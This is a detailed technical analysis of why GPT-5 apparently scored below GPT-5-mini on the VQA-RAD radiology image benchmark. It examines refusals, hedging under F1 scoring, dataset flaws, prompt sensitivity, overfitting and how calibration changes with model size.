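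Wang and colleagues probably took their GPT-4o score on VQA-RAD from earlier work by Yan and colleagues, since both report 69.91%. Yan and colleagues used 236 questions, made up of the 118 "yes" questions and an opposite question that medical experts wrote for each. The score matches 165 correct answers out of 236, or 69.915%, if the last digit is cut off instead of rounded, as other scores in the same table require. It does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 251. If Wang and colleagues did copy the score, it covers different questions from their GPT-5 scores, and the one-point lead of GPT-5 over GPT-4o means little. Copying would also explain why both of the group's GPT-5 papers contain the 69.91% figure. It would not explain why the papers agree on the other three scores, so a single set of GPT-5 results remains the most likely source of those.

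### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model that declines to answer gets no credit on a test that counts only correct answers, though some tests use scoring rules that reward abstention. If GPT-5 would have been right on 75% of the questions it declined, it would lose ten correct answers on average by declining about 13 of the 251 questions, or only 5%. If it declined only where it would have been guessing between "yes" and "no", it would have to decline 20 questions to lose that many.

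If caution lowered a model's score, some of its saved answers would have no letter, and its accuracy on the rest would be normal. For example, if GPT-5 left 13 questions unanswered, its 178 correct answers would come from 238 attempts, an accuracy of 74.8%, which is almost the same as GPT-5-mini's 74.9%.

On text questions, refusals are far too rare to have such an effect. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four commercial models on open medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of the questions and the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06%. None of the four models declined any question in English. At GPT-5.4's rate, even one refusal in 251 questions would be unlikely.

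Refusals can be much more common when the question comes with a medical image. GPT-4V was 66.1% accurate on the ProbMed questions about whether an image showed anything abnormal, and refusals made up 32.5% of its errors, so it declined about 11% of these questions. That is twice the rate needed for a loss of ten on VQA-RAD. Gemini Pro declined none. But GPT-4V dates from 2023, and its refusals are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 declines.

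*JMed48k* (2026) gives more direct evidence on GPT-5, using questions from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions. The researchers removed the figures from questions that came with one and asked the models to answer them. GPT-5 declined 289 questions and GPT-5-mini declined 524, so the smaller model was more cautious here. When told to guess on the questions they had declined, both models got about 25% right, close to the 20% expected by chance, so they had missed few correct answers by declining. Every VQA-RAD question has its image, so both models should decline less often there, and this result cannot show which of them would decline more.

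A missing answer can also result from a formatting error. Inspect Evals' *VQA-RAD*, a public implementation of the benchmark, prompts the model to write its answer after "ANSWER:" and searches for that pattern to extract it. A model that identifies the finding correctly but ignores the format gets no credit. A refusal also gets no credit, so someone looking for caution would have to read the unscored replies.

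### Hedged answers to open questions

Hedging matters most when a test scores free-text answers by comparing words. A common measure is tokenized F1. The scoring program splits the model's answer and the reference answer into tokens, here simply words, and counts how many they share. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the model's answer. F1 combines the two:

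$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}.$$

If the reference is "pneumothorax" and the model writes "possible small right pneumothorax", one of its four words matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. A few variations show where the points go:

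| Model's answer | F1 against "pneumothorax" |
|---|---|
| pneumothorax | 1.00 |
| possible pneumothorax | 0.67 |
| small right pneumothorax | 0.50 |
| possible small right pneumothorax | 0.40 |
| no pneumothorax | 0.67 |

The word "possible" lowers the score, but so does any other extra word. An answer that adds the size and side of the pneumothorax scores lower than one that only hedges, even if the details are correct. The opposite answer, "no pneumothorax", scores the same as "possible pneumothorax" and higher than the two longer correct answers. A low F1 score is therefore weak evidence of caution. A researcher could test whether hedging is responsible by removing the hedging words from both models' answers and scoring them again. If the gap between their scores hardly changes, the larger model may be writing more detailed answers, or it may be wrong more often.

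The stricter alternative is exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference, apart from details such as capital letters. "Possible pneumothorax" therefore scores zero if the reference is "pneumothorax". Many tests instead use a second language model to compare the meaning of the two answers. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-5.2 got 19.5% of VQA-RAD's open questions right in a run scored by exact match and 57.0% in a run scored by a model judge. Most of the difference probably comes from synonyms and longer phrasing rather than hedging, since clinicians can describe the same finding in several ways. Both runs used exact match for the closed questions, and those scores were nearly the same, at 78.1% and 77.3%.

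A model judge also makes errors. Butsanets and colleagues had two reviewers check 380 judgements on open questions and found 90.6% agreement overall. On questions about specific diseases, the judge agreed with one reviewer 81% of the time and with the other 77%. It had instructions to accept answers with a similar meaning but no rule for hedged ones, so it is unclear how it would treat "possible pneumothorax". A judge that is stricter about hedging than a radiologist could still lower a cautious model's score.

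Hedging cannot explain the original GPT-5 result, because Wang and colleagues scored only the letter of the chosen option. A model could hedge throughout its reasoning and still get full credit for the right letter. Hedging is a more plausible factor in MedGemma's word-overlap scores on VQA-RAD, where the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter model by about three points. But longer answers from the larger model could produce a similar gap with or without hedging, so the first check would be to compare the lengths of the two models' answers.

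## What VQA-RAD measures, and why model sizes can change places on it

VQA-RAD tests basic reading of single radiology images. Lau and colleagues took 315 images from MedPix, an open archive of teaching cases: 104 CT or MRI scans of the head, 107 chest X-rays and 104 CT scans of the abdomen, each from a different patient. Fifteen volunteers wrote questions about the images and supplied the reference answers. They were medical students and clinical fellows who had finished their core clinical training, and only one was applying to train in radiology.

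Each volunteer first wrote questions about 20 images, phrased as they would ask a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer. For another 20 images, each volunteer reworded someone else's questions, once freely and once by filling in a template. This produced 3,515 questions in total: 1,515 originals, 733 free rewordings and 1,267 template versions.

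More than a third of the original questions ask whether something is present, such as a fracture or a mass. Others ask about size, position or the type of scan. The typical answer is a single word. Few questions need knowledge from outside the image, because Lau and colleagues wanted to avoid exam-style questions that depend on epidemiology or treatment. A larger model's extra medical knowledge is therefore of little use, which may be why GPT-5's wide lead over GPT-5-mini on MedXpertQA did not carry over to VQA-RAD.

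The original yes/no questions are balanced overall, with 405 "yes" answers and 406 "no" answers, but not within every type of question. In the test portion, the correct answer is "no" for 58.2% of the original closed questions about presence and "yes" for the other 41.8%, so a bias towards "no" lowers accuracy only a little on these questions. In the earlier worked example, with a d′ of 1.5, moving the criterion to 0.62 lowered accuracy by four percentage points when half of the correct answers were "yes". The same move would lower it by only about one point on the presence questions. To lose ten questions through caution, GPT-5 would need a stronger bias or one that also affected other types of question.

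### Questions that share an image

Most researchers use a version of VQA-RAD without the template questions, which has 2,244 question-answer pairs. Its test set has 451 questions, 251 closed and 200 open. Lau and colleagues chose 300 original questions at random and added 151 rewordings of them. The test set covers only 203 images, an average of 2.2 questions per image.

Questions about the same image are not independent. A model that fails to see an enlarged heart will probably get both "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is cardiomegaly present?" wrong, since they ask the same thing. The usual formulas count this as two separate errors, which makes the error bars too narrow. If each image has m questions and the results for one image have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

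$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With two closed questions per image and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3. The 251 closed questions would then carry as much information as 193 independent ones, and the margin of error for the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini would grow from 7.8 to 8.9 percentage points. These values of m and ρ are only illustrative, because calculating the real ones requires the individual answers.

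Shared images also affect McNemar's test. Suppose that only GPT-5-mini was right on 14 questions and only GPT-5 on 4, which gives the observed difference of ten and a p-value of 0.03. If those 18 questions were nine questions and their rewordings, with the same result for both wordings, there would be only nine separate results, split 7 to 2, and the p-value would be 0.18. A better method is to resample whole images, each with all its questions, and recalculate the gap each time.

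Rewording a question can change a model's result. When Lau and colleagues tested an early model on the 151 pairs, its results differed between the two wordings in 48 of them. For example, it correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the heart was enlarged but wrongly answered "no" when asked about cardiomegaly. Current models are probably more consistent, but part of a small gap between models could still depend on which wordings the dataset happens to contain.

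### Shared training images and doubtful answers

Lau and colleagues chose the test questions at random without keeping questions about the same image together, so some images appear in both the training and test portions, with different questions. A model trained on the training portion might learn that a particular scan shows a lesion in the right lung, which would help it answer a test question about the same scan.

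Google researchers responded with a "balanced split", in which no image appears in both portions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) uses this split and warns that scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the original split. Wang and colleagues did not train the GPT-5 models on VQA-RAD, but the dataset has been public since 2018, so OpenAI may have included it in the models' training data. That data may also include the MedPix images and their captions from other sources.

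Another problem is that the reference answers were only partly checked. The volunteers answered according to their own level of knowledge, with the help of captions that described some of the findings. A second volunteer checked about 75% of the original and freely reworded questions, and agreement averaged 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test set includes questions that no second volunteer checked. The team looked up case records and consulted radiologists for only 280 question-answer pairs.

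Random errors in the reference answers cannot by themselves explain a reversal. If a share e of the yes/no references is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to which model is right, a true gap of g shrinks on average to (1 − 2e)g but keeps its direction. Errors that favour one model could produce a reversal, because when two models disagree on a yes/no question, correcting a wrong reference takes a point from one and gives it to the other. Five such errors, on 2% of the closed questions, could create the entire ten-question gap. This could happen if GPT-5 saw small findings that the volunteers had missed. Radiologists could check this by reviewing only the questions on which the two models disagreed.

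On the balanced split, very different models have similar accuracy on closed questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives 69.1% for the small medical model MedGemma 4B, 70.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 71.4% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71.9% for OpenAI's o3. Wrong or ambiguous reference answers may limit all their scores, or the models may share weaknesses in reading images. In either case, model size can make little difference to accuracy.

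### Prompt wording and answer extraction

Small changes to a prompt can move scores by more than the four points that separate GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 100 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, as either "Pneumonia" or "No Pneumonia". With "Pneumonia" listed first, MedGemma 4B and the general model it is based on, Gemma 3 4B, both got 56% right. With the order reversed, MedGemma rose to 75% and Gemma fell to 52%, a gap of 23 points.

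The published scores also imply that answer order changed MedGemma's response bias. It recognised about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false alarms in either order. Wang and colleagues also had the models choose a lettered option, so the order of the options could have affected how often GPT-5 answered "no".

Instructions about answer length also affect how cautious a model appears. Averaged over four diseases, MedGemma 4B declined to answer or gave no clear answer in 1% of cases when the prompt asked for one word, and in 38% without that instruction. The model and images were the same, so a difference in caution between two tests can come entirely from the prompt.

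On VQA-RAD, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, gave two medical models their own earlier reasoning as evidence, with its content unchanged. Among the questions eligible for analysis, this changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, compared with answers based on the image alone. Wang and colleagues had the GPT-5 models write out their reasoning before choosing a letter. Two models could therefore read an image equally well and still choose different letters because of what they had written first.

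The program that extracts a model's answers can affect its score as much as the prompt does. *ModaLens* (2026) tested a medical model on 52 VQA-RAD questions and first recorded an accuracy of 65.4%, which rose to 73.1% after a correction to the answer extraction.

### Answering without the image

Models can answer some VQA-RAD questions from the text alone, because the wording makes one answer more likely. Butsanets and colleagues removed the images from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and several models still got between 11.5% and 33% of the open questions right. On the open questions in their own RadImageNet-VQA, which they designed to avoid such clues, the models got 2% to 10% right without the images.

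*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) reports a more detailed test of three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 VQA-RAD questions: the original, one further trained on medical text, and one further trained on medical images and text. Each version answered the questions with the correct image, with a blank grey image and with a randomly chosen image from the dataset. The table adds the comparable results from *ModaLens*.

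| Model | Correct image | Blank or no image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 44% | 45% |
| With medical text training | 63% | 51% | 49% |
| With medical image training | 63% | 44% | 46% |
| Model in *ModaLens* (52 questions) | 73.1% | 53.8% | – |

The correct image adds 10 to 19 percentage points to each score, so only part of the score reflects the ability to read images. The four-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini is small compared with a total score of over 70%, but fairly large compared with the points the image adds. A modest difference in how the two models use the image could produce the gap.

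Training on medical text, without any medical images, raised the score by nine points, as much as training with images did. All three versions of Qwen have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gain. The gain is also uncertain because the samples are small. In a follow-up that again used 100 VQA-RAD questions, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found that a newly trained model scored six points higher than the original Qwen, with a 95% interval from −6 to +18.

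Zafar and colleagues also counted how often the answer changed when they swapped the image. The image-trained version changed its answer on only 29% of the questions, and they concluded that the other 71% of its answers did not depend on the image. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that uses the image should still answer "no" for two different chest X-rays without a pneumothorax. *ModaLens* reports that 61.5% of answers changed after a swap, so reliance on the image also seems to vary a lot between models.

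*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* describes a stricter test that replaces each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer is correct. Even the systems that used the image repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were wrong for the new X-rays. On the full set of questions, a text-only model beat two systems that received the images. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, and scored 91.8% on a block of questions in which every finding was present, so a strong response bias can look like skill if it matches the answer key.

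### MedGemma, a second size reversal

MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open general-purpose models. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives scores for both families at 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The scores are tokenized F1, the measure of word overlap described earlier.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 33.6 | 42.7 | 49.9 | 46.7 |
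| SLAKE | 40.2 | 42.5 | 72.3 | 70.3 |

Before medical training, Gemma 3 27B was ahead of Gemma 3 4B by 9.1 points on VQA-RAD and 2.3 on SLAKE. After it, the larger model was behind by 3.2 and 2.0 points. If size alone made models cautious enough to lose points on small radiology datasets, the larger model should have been behind before the training too. Size could still matter, but only in combination with the training, for example if the training made the larger model more hesitant.

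The reversal could also be due to chance. If the scores are treated as independent and the balanced split has about as many test questions as the original, the margin of error for the difference between two models on VQA-RAD is up to 6.5 points. For SLAKE, which has 1,061 test questions, it is about four points. Both MedGemma reversals are within these margins. The change in the effect of size on VQA-RAD, from +9.1 to −3.2, is harder to explain by chance. The *MedGemma Technical Report* calls the results for the 27B image model preliminary.

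**Training data.** Medical training raised the 4B model's VQA-RAD score by 16.3 points and the 27B model's by only 4.0. Both trained on 1,391 VQA-RAD question-answer pairs during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also trained on material from SLAKE. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the 27B model had the same training as the 4B model plus two datasets about health records and the location of anatomical structures in chest X-rays. These may have made it slightly less likely to give the short answers that score well on VQA-RAD. The larger model also started from a higher score, so it had less to gain from learning the format.

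A later release shows how much training can matter when size stays the same. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, the new 4B model scored 48.1 on VQA-RAD and 59.8 on SLAKE. Its SLAKE score was 12.5 points below the first 4B model's, a drop six times as large as the gap between the two original sizes. Google added training on 3D scans, tissue slides and other material, and described the losses as a trade-off for broader abilities. It also changed the prompt for both datasets, so training may not explain the whole drop.

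**Image reading.** In Gemma 3, the 4B and 27B models use the same kind of image encoder, a 400-million-parameter component that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Nearly all of the 27B model's extra parameters process language, which could lead the model to rely more on the question and less on the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) offers some support from a different set of questions. MedGemma 27B gave the same answer with a blank image as with the real one 84% to 89% of the time, the highest rate among the models tested. Such a model might lose points on VQA-RAD while answering confidently rather than cautiously.

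The VQA-RAD prompt for the original MedGemma asked for a "very short, definitive, and concise answer", a single word if possible. This discourages hedging, but a model can still add a harmless word. If the reference is one word, a correct answer with one extra word scores 67 instead of 100. Adding one word to one answer in ten would lower the average by about 3.3 points, slightly more than the gap between the two sizes.

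Google's results for written chest X-ray reports show that style can have effects of this size. The final version of MedGemma 4B scored 21.9, and an earlier training stage scored 29.5. The model card attributes the gap to differences in reporting style.

Accuracy on closed questions would help to separate style from ability, since word overlap matters little when the answer is "yes" or "no". Gemma 3 4B scored 48.7% on these questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 59.4% and MedGemma 4B scored 69.1%. Google did not publish the figure for MedGemma 27B. If it is above 69.1%, the reversal comes from the open questions, where the length and phrasing of an answer affect its score.

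According to the model card, all MedGemma 27B results use test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer, for example by generating several attempts and picking the best. The note appears below the table of text-only tests, so it may not apply to the image tests. If it does, the 27B model scored lower than the smaller model despite the extra computation, although longer reasoning could also have made its answers wordier. The *MedGemma Technical Report* describes a single run per question unless stated otherwise, so extra computation probably didn't affect the VQA-RAD scores.

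MedGemma 27B also lost to the 4B model on a larger dataset, scoring 45.3 against 50.1 on CXR14, a chest X-ray test with 1,962 images. On EyePACS, a set of 3,161 retina photographs, the 27B model did better, by 75.3% to 64.9%. Neither the size nor the specialisation of a dataset predicts which model does better.

### Could the smaller model have overfitted?

Wang and colleagues' other explanation for the GPT-5 result is that GPT-5-mini had overfitted to VQA-RAD. This would require OpenAI's training data to include VQA-RAD or something very similar, and GPT-5-mini to have benefited from it more than GPT-5 did.

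The first is plausible because Google says it trained MedGemma on VQA-RAD. The *MedGemma Technical Report* also notes that newer models tend to do better on older public tests, which raises the possibility that test questions leaked into their training data.

The second is less obvious. A larger network has more capacity to memorise, so if both models had seen the same questions equally often, GPT-5 should have remembered at least as many as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini might still have benefited more if OpenAI trained it on a different mix of data or gave more weight to short medical questions. MedGemma shows that a smaller model can gain far more from the same training, though not necessarily by overfitting. The 4B model gained 16.3 points on VQA-RAD, close to its gains of 15.5 and 18.1 points on CheXpert and CXR14, two chest X-ray tests that Google kept out of its training data, so it had evidently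 learned something that carried over to new images.

The GPT-5 scores on SLAKE are weak evidence against overfitting. SLAKE is also small and public, so one might expect a model overfitted to such datasets to do unusually well on it. GPT-5-mini instead scored about five points below GPT-5, although the doubts about that paper's labels apply here too.

A direct test would compare the two models on three kinds of new material:

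- **New wordings of the existing questions.** If GPT-5-mini has memorised the phrasing, its accuracy should fall more than GPT-5's. The 151 rewordings in the test portion are unsuitable, because they are as public as the originals.
- **The original questions with a blank image.** A model that has memorised question-answer pairs should still get many of them right. This works only for distinctive questions, since "Is the heart enlarged?" has different answers for different images.
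- **New questions about unpublished images.** Clinicians would write them under the rules that Lau and colleagues used. If overfitting explains the whole reversal, GPT-5-mini's lead should disappear.

The last test is the most informative, but it would take the most work. It would need the 490 to 990 questions estimated earlier for a paired comparison, or more if several questions shared an image.

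## How confidence and calibration change with size

Larger models are usually at least as confident as smaller ones from the same family. Where calibration improves with size, it does so mainly because larger models get more answers right while their confidence stays high. This is true of most of the text-only models and most of the models that read medical images.

### Confidence on medical images

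Byun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured confidence on VQA-RAD at several model sizes. They tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families. They also used the English part of SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, a set of 500 questions about radiology images. They sampled 20 answers to each question, took the most common one as the model's prediction, and measured confidence as the agreement among the answers.

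The table gives the results on VQA-RAD. The gap is the overconfidence gap in percentage points. The closed-question figures for InternVL3-2B are calculated from its overall and open-question results.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Confidence, all | Gap | Accuracy, closed | Confidence, closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.1% | 86.4% | 30.3 | 68.9% | 94.9% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.8% | 93.7% | 33.0 | 74.1% | 97.4% | 23.3 |
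| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.4% | 97.5% | 32.0 | 76.5% | 97.5% | 21.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 53.7% | 76.6% | 22.9 | 63% | 84% | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 82.1% | 20.9 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 13.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 61.4% | 74.6% | 13.2 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.7% | 62.9% | 15.2 | 60.6% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 51.6% | 72.4% | 20.8 | 55.8% | 73.7% | 17.9 |

The three families allow five comparisons between adjacent sizes. Overall confidence rose with size in four and fell only from InternVL3-8B to InternVL3-38B. Across all three datasets, it rose in 11 of 15 comparisons. If larger models were generally more cautious on small radiology datasets, confidence should have fallen in most of these comparisons.

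On the closed questions of VQA-RAD, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in four of the five comparisons, so the larger models were usually less overconfident. But in three of those four, confidence rose or stayed level and the gap shrank because accuracy rose more, so the smaller gap cannot explain a lower score.

### The two drops in accuracy

In two of the comparisons, larger models scored lower on the closed questions of VQA-RAD, so these two comparisons are the closest parallels to the reported GPT-5 result.

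LLaVA-NeXT-34B got 140 of the 251 questions right and LLaVA-NeXT-7B got 152. This 12-question gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but here the larger model was about three percentage points *more* confident, so low confidence cannot explain the reversal. The 34B model's accuracy was only a little above the roughly 53% that a model would get by always answering "no". A response bias towards "no" could explain the reversal, since a model can repeat that answer very consistently.

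InternVL3-38B fits the caution hypothesis better. It got 187 questions right, three fewer than the 8-billion-parameter version, and its confidence was almost nine points lower. But if we treat the scores as independent samples, the margin of error is about eight points for each of the two comparisons, so both drops in score could be due to chance.

The most common answer can still be right when a model's samples agree less often. Scoring here uses the most common answer, so a model that answers "yes" in 16 of 20 samples gets the same credit as one that answers "yes" every time. The first model can lose points on a test that takes only one answer per question, because it will sometimes give its less common answer. If InternVL3's confidence were the same on right and wrong answers, a single random sample per question would be right about 70% of the time for the 8B model and 65% for the 38B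 model, and the gap would grow from one point to five.

Wang and colleagues scored one letter per question, so GPT-5 might have lost points if its answers varied more between runs than GPT-5-mini's. That loss would come from inconsistency rather than a tendency to give safer answers. Running each question 20 times and scoring the most common answer would largely remove the effect.

On the 64 closed questions of VQA-Med, the larger model scored lower in two more cases. Qwen3-VL-32B got 45 right, against 48 for the 8B version, and its confidence was higher (100% against 98%). InternVL3-38B got 39 right, against 50 for the 8B version, and its confidence was lower (84.8% against 90.5%). Across the three datasets, closed-question accuracy dropped with size four times, twice with higher confidence and twice with lower. Both drops with lower confidence involve InternVL3-38B, so they may reflect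 something particular to that model.

### Overconfidence at every size

Every model was overconfident on all three datasets, on both closed and open questions. The smallest gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.6 points, for InternVL3-38B on the closed questions of SLAKE.

Byun and colleagues concluded that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. They compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of neighbouring model sizes on closed questions, open questions and both together, calculating ECE with equal numbers of answers in each group. The larger model was better calibrated in eight comparisons and worse in seven. The 15 comparisons are not independent, because the combined figures include the closed and open questions, and two irregularities in the data also affect the count.

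On the open questions of VQA-Med, InternVL3-38B had an accuracy of only 17.4%, compared with 41.7% for the 8B model and 31.9% for the 2B model. Its confidence was about 62%, almost the same as the 8B model's. The 38B model did slightly better than the 8B model on the open questions of VQA-RAD, so a general inability to answer such questions is unlikely to explain its low accuracy on VQA-Med.

The prompt may partly explain the collapse. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 38B model's ECE on these questions fell from 0.444 to 0.262, close to the 8B model's 0.236. The scoring may also have contributed, because a small language model judged the open answers. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it rejected 19 of the 77 answers that a human expert accepted. If the 38B model phrased its answers unusually, it could have lost many points. The collapse accounts for two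 of the seven cases in which the larger model was worse calibrated.

The second irregularity is that LLaVA-NeXT-34B's overall accuracy on VQA-RAD is consistent with its results on closed and open questions only if the overall figure includes about 65 of the 200 open questions. The others may have had no usable answers. If the two types of question were weighted as in the full test, the model's accuracy would be about 47%, slightly below the 7B model's, and its confidence would be about 71%, still well above the 7B model's 62.9%.

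The effect of size on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured and on the type of question. When the models stated their confidence as a number, ECE on the closed questions of VQA-RAD fell with size in all five comparisons. For LLaVA-NeXT it fell from 0.357 to 0.270, but ECE based on repeated answers rose from 0.133 to 0.212. On the open questions, the ECE of stated confidence rose with size in three comparisons and fell in two.

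### Text-only models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions to show that larger language models were better calibrated. Earlier work on other neural networks had instead linked larger size to more overconfidence.

Since then, researchers have begun to test chat models after post-training, which can change calibration. They often ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead of reading token probabilities. With results at many model sizes, they can also check whether better calibration comes from higher accuracy or lower confidence.

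Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 80 models from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions on subjects from physics to law. In general, larger models were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the gains levelled off at the larger sizes.

The published tables do not list mean confidence, but it can be at most accuracy plus ECE, because the overconfidence gap can never exceed the ECE. Mean confidence equals this sum if the model is overconfident in every confidence group, which is probably nearly true of most of these models, given how overconfident they are. The table applies this calculation to the stated confidence of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

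| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 91% | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 90% | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 90% | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 91% | 0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 90% | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 93% | 0.689 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 63.5% | 0.243 | 88% | 0.712 |
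| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.1% | 0.168 | 93% | 0.765 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 97% | 0.748 |

The Qwen3 models seem to state a confidence of about 90% at every size. The smallest is right a quarter of the time and the largest about 70% of the time, so calibration improves greatly without any sign of growing caution. (The smallest models also gave many replies in the wrong format, which the researchers excluded, so their figures are less certain.)

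GPT-4.1 is the nearest available comparison for the GPT-5 sizes, because OpenAI makes both and sells each in full, mini and nano versions. The full GPT-4.1 probably stated higher confidence than GPT-4.1-mini, and its calibration was slightly worse. Scores for how certain the wording sounded show a similar pattern, with an upper limit of 96% for the full model and 95% for mini. Only token probabilities put the full model lower, at no more than 87% against 89%. GPT-5 may differ from GPT-4.1, and a text test cannot show how either would treat an X-ray, but these results give little reason to expect the full-size GPT-5 to be more cautious than the smaller versions.

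Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, observed the same pattern directly in smaller models. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions. Accuracy rose with size within every family, but the median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 33.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 91.8% for the largest, and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen argues that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, "not because larger models hedge".

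### Easy questions and a sign of underconfidence

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) seems at first to show that larger models become more overconfident on easy questions. Chhikara tested nine models on factual questions of varying difficulty. The models answered each question twice, once in free text and once by choosing from the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones.

In free-text answers, the larger GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini on both hard and easy questions. On SimpleQA, the hardest set, GPT-4o had 35.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.450, compared with 8.5% and 0.750 for GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was 27 points higher and ECE 30 points lower, so most of the improvement in calibration again came from higher accuracy. On the easy TriviaQA questions, ECE was 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.104 for GPT-4o-mini.

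The order reversed when the models chose from options on TriviaQA. GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.083 and mini's fell to 0.065. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the larger model's confidence, but this does not fit the figures. GPT-4o got only 4.4% of these questions wrong, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add at most 0.044 to its ECE. The rest, nearly half of the total, must come from groups of answers in which GPT-4o's confidence was below its accuracy.

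If the published figures are correct, GPT-4o, a large model, was underconfident on many easy multiple-choice questions, which is the kind of caution Wang and colleagues had in mind. There is no sign that this caution lowered its score. GPT-4o-mini answered 87.8% of the same questions correctly, almost eight percentage points below GPT-4o.

### Radiology questions in text

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters on 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions, a test similar in size to the closed part of VQA-RAD. A radiologist labelled the wrong options that could seriously harm a patient. The study measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers, where 100% means that all the answers were the same.

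The models averaged 73.5% accuracy without any reference material, and 12.0% of all answers were dangerous errors. Mean confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on dangerous errors, two thirds of which had a confidence of at least 80%. The models as a group were evidently not cautious, even on a small, specialised dataset.

The same research shows that accuracy can rise without reducing confident dangerous errors. A system that searched a radiology reference site in several steps raised accuracy to 78.1%, but confident dangerous errors stayed at 8.0% of all answers. A short explanation written by a clinician who knew the correct answer raised accuracy to 94.1% and cut these errors to 1.6%.

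These results are more about the information a model receives than about its size. The researchers attributed 38% of the variation in confident dangerous errors to the test condition and 17% to the model family. A family contains models of several sizes, so the 17% figure does not isolate the effect of size.

Models can also be overconfident when they predict whether they will complete a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but the gaps still grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. The large model was the best calibrated, but it comes from a different family, so training as well as size may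 explain the difference.

### What Platt scaling can correct

Platt scaling, the correction mentioned earlier, reduces overconfidence without changing a model or any of its answers. Fitting its curve takes a set of questions whose correct answers are known. In the version that Shen uses, the curve turns an original confidence c into

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

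The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value, and σ turns that number back into a probability. The slope a stretches or compresses differences in confidence, and b moves all the values up or down.

In the earlier worked example, the model got four of five answers right at 90% confidence and three of five at 50%. The best fit has a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.41. It lowers 90% to 80% and raises 50% to 60%, so confidence matches accuracy in both groups. The ECE falls from 0.10 to zero, while the number of correct answers stays at seven out of ten.

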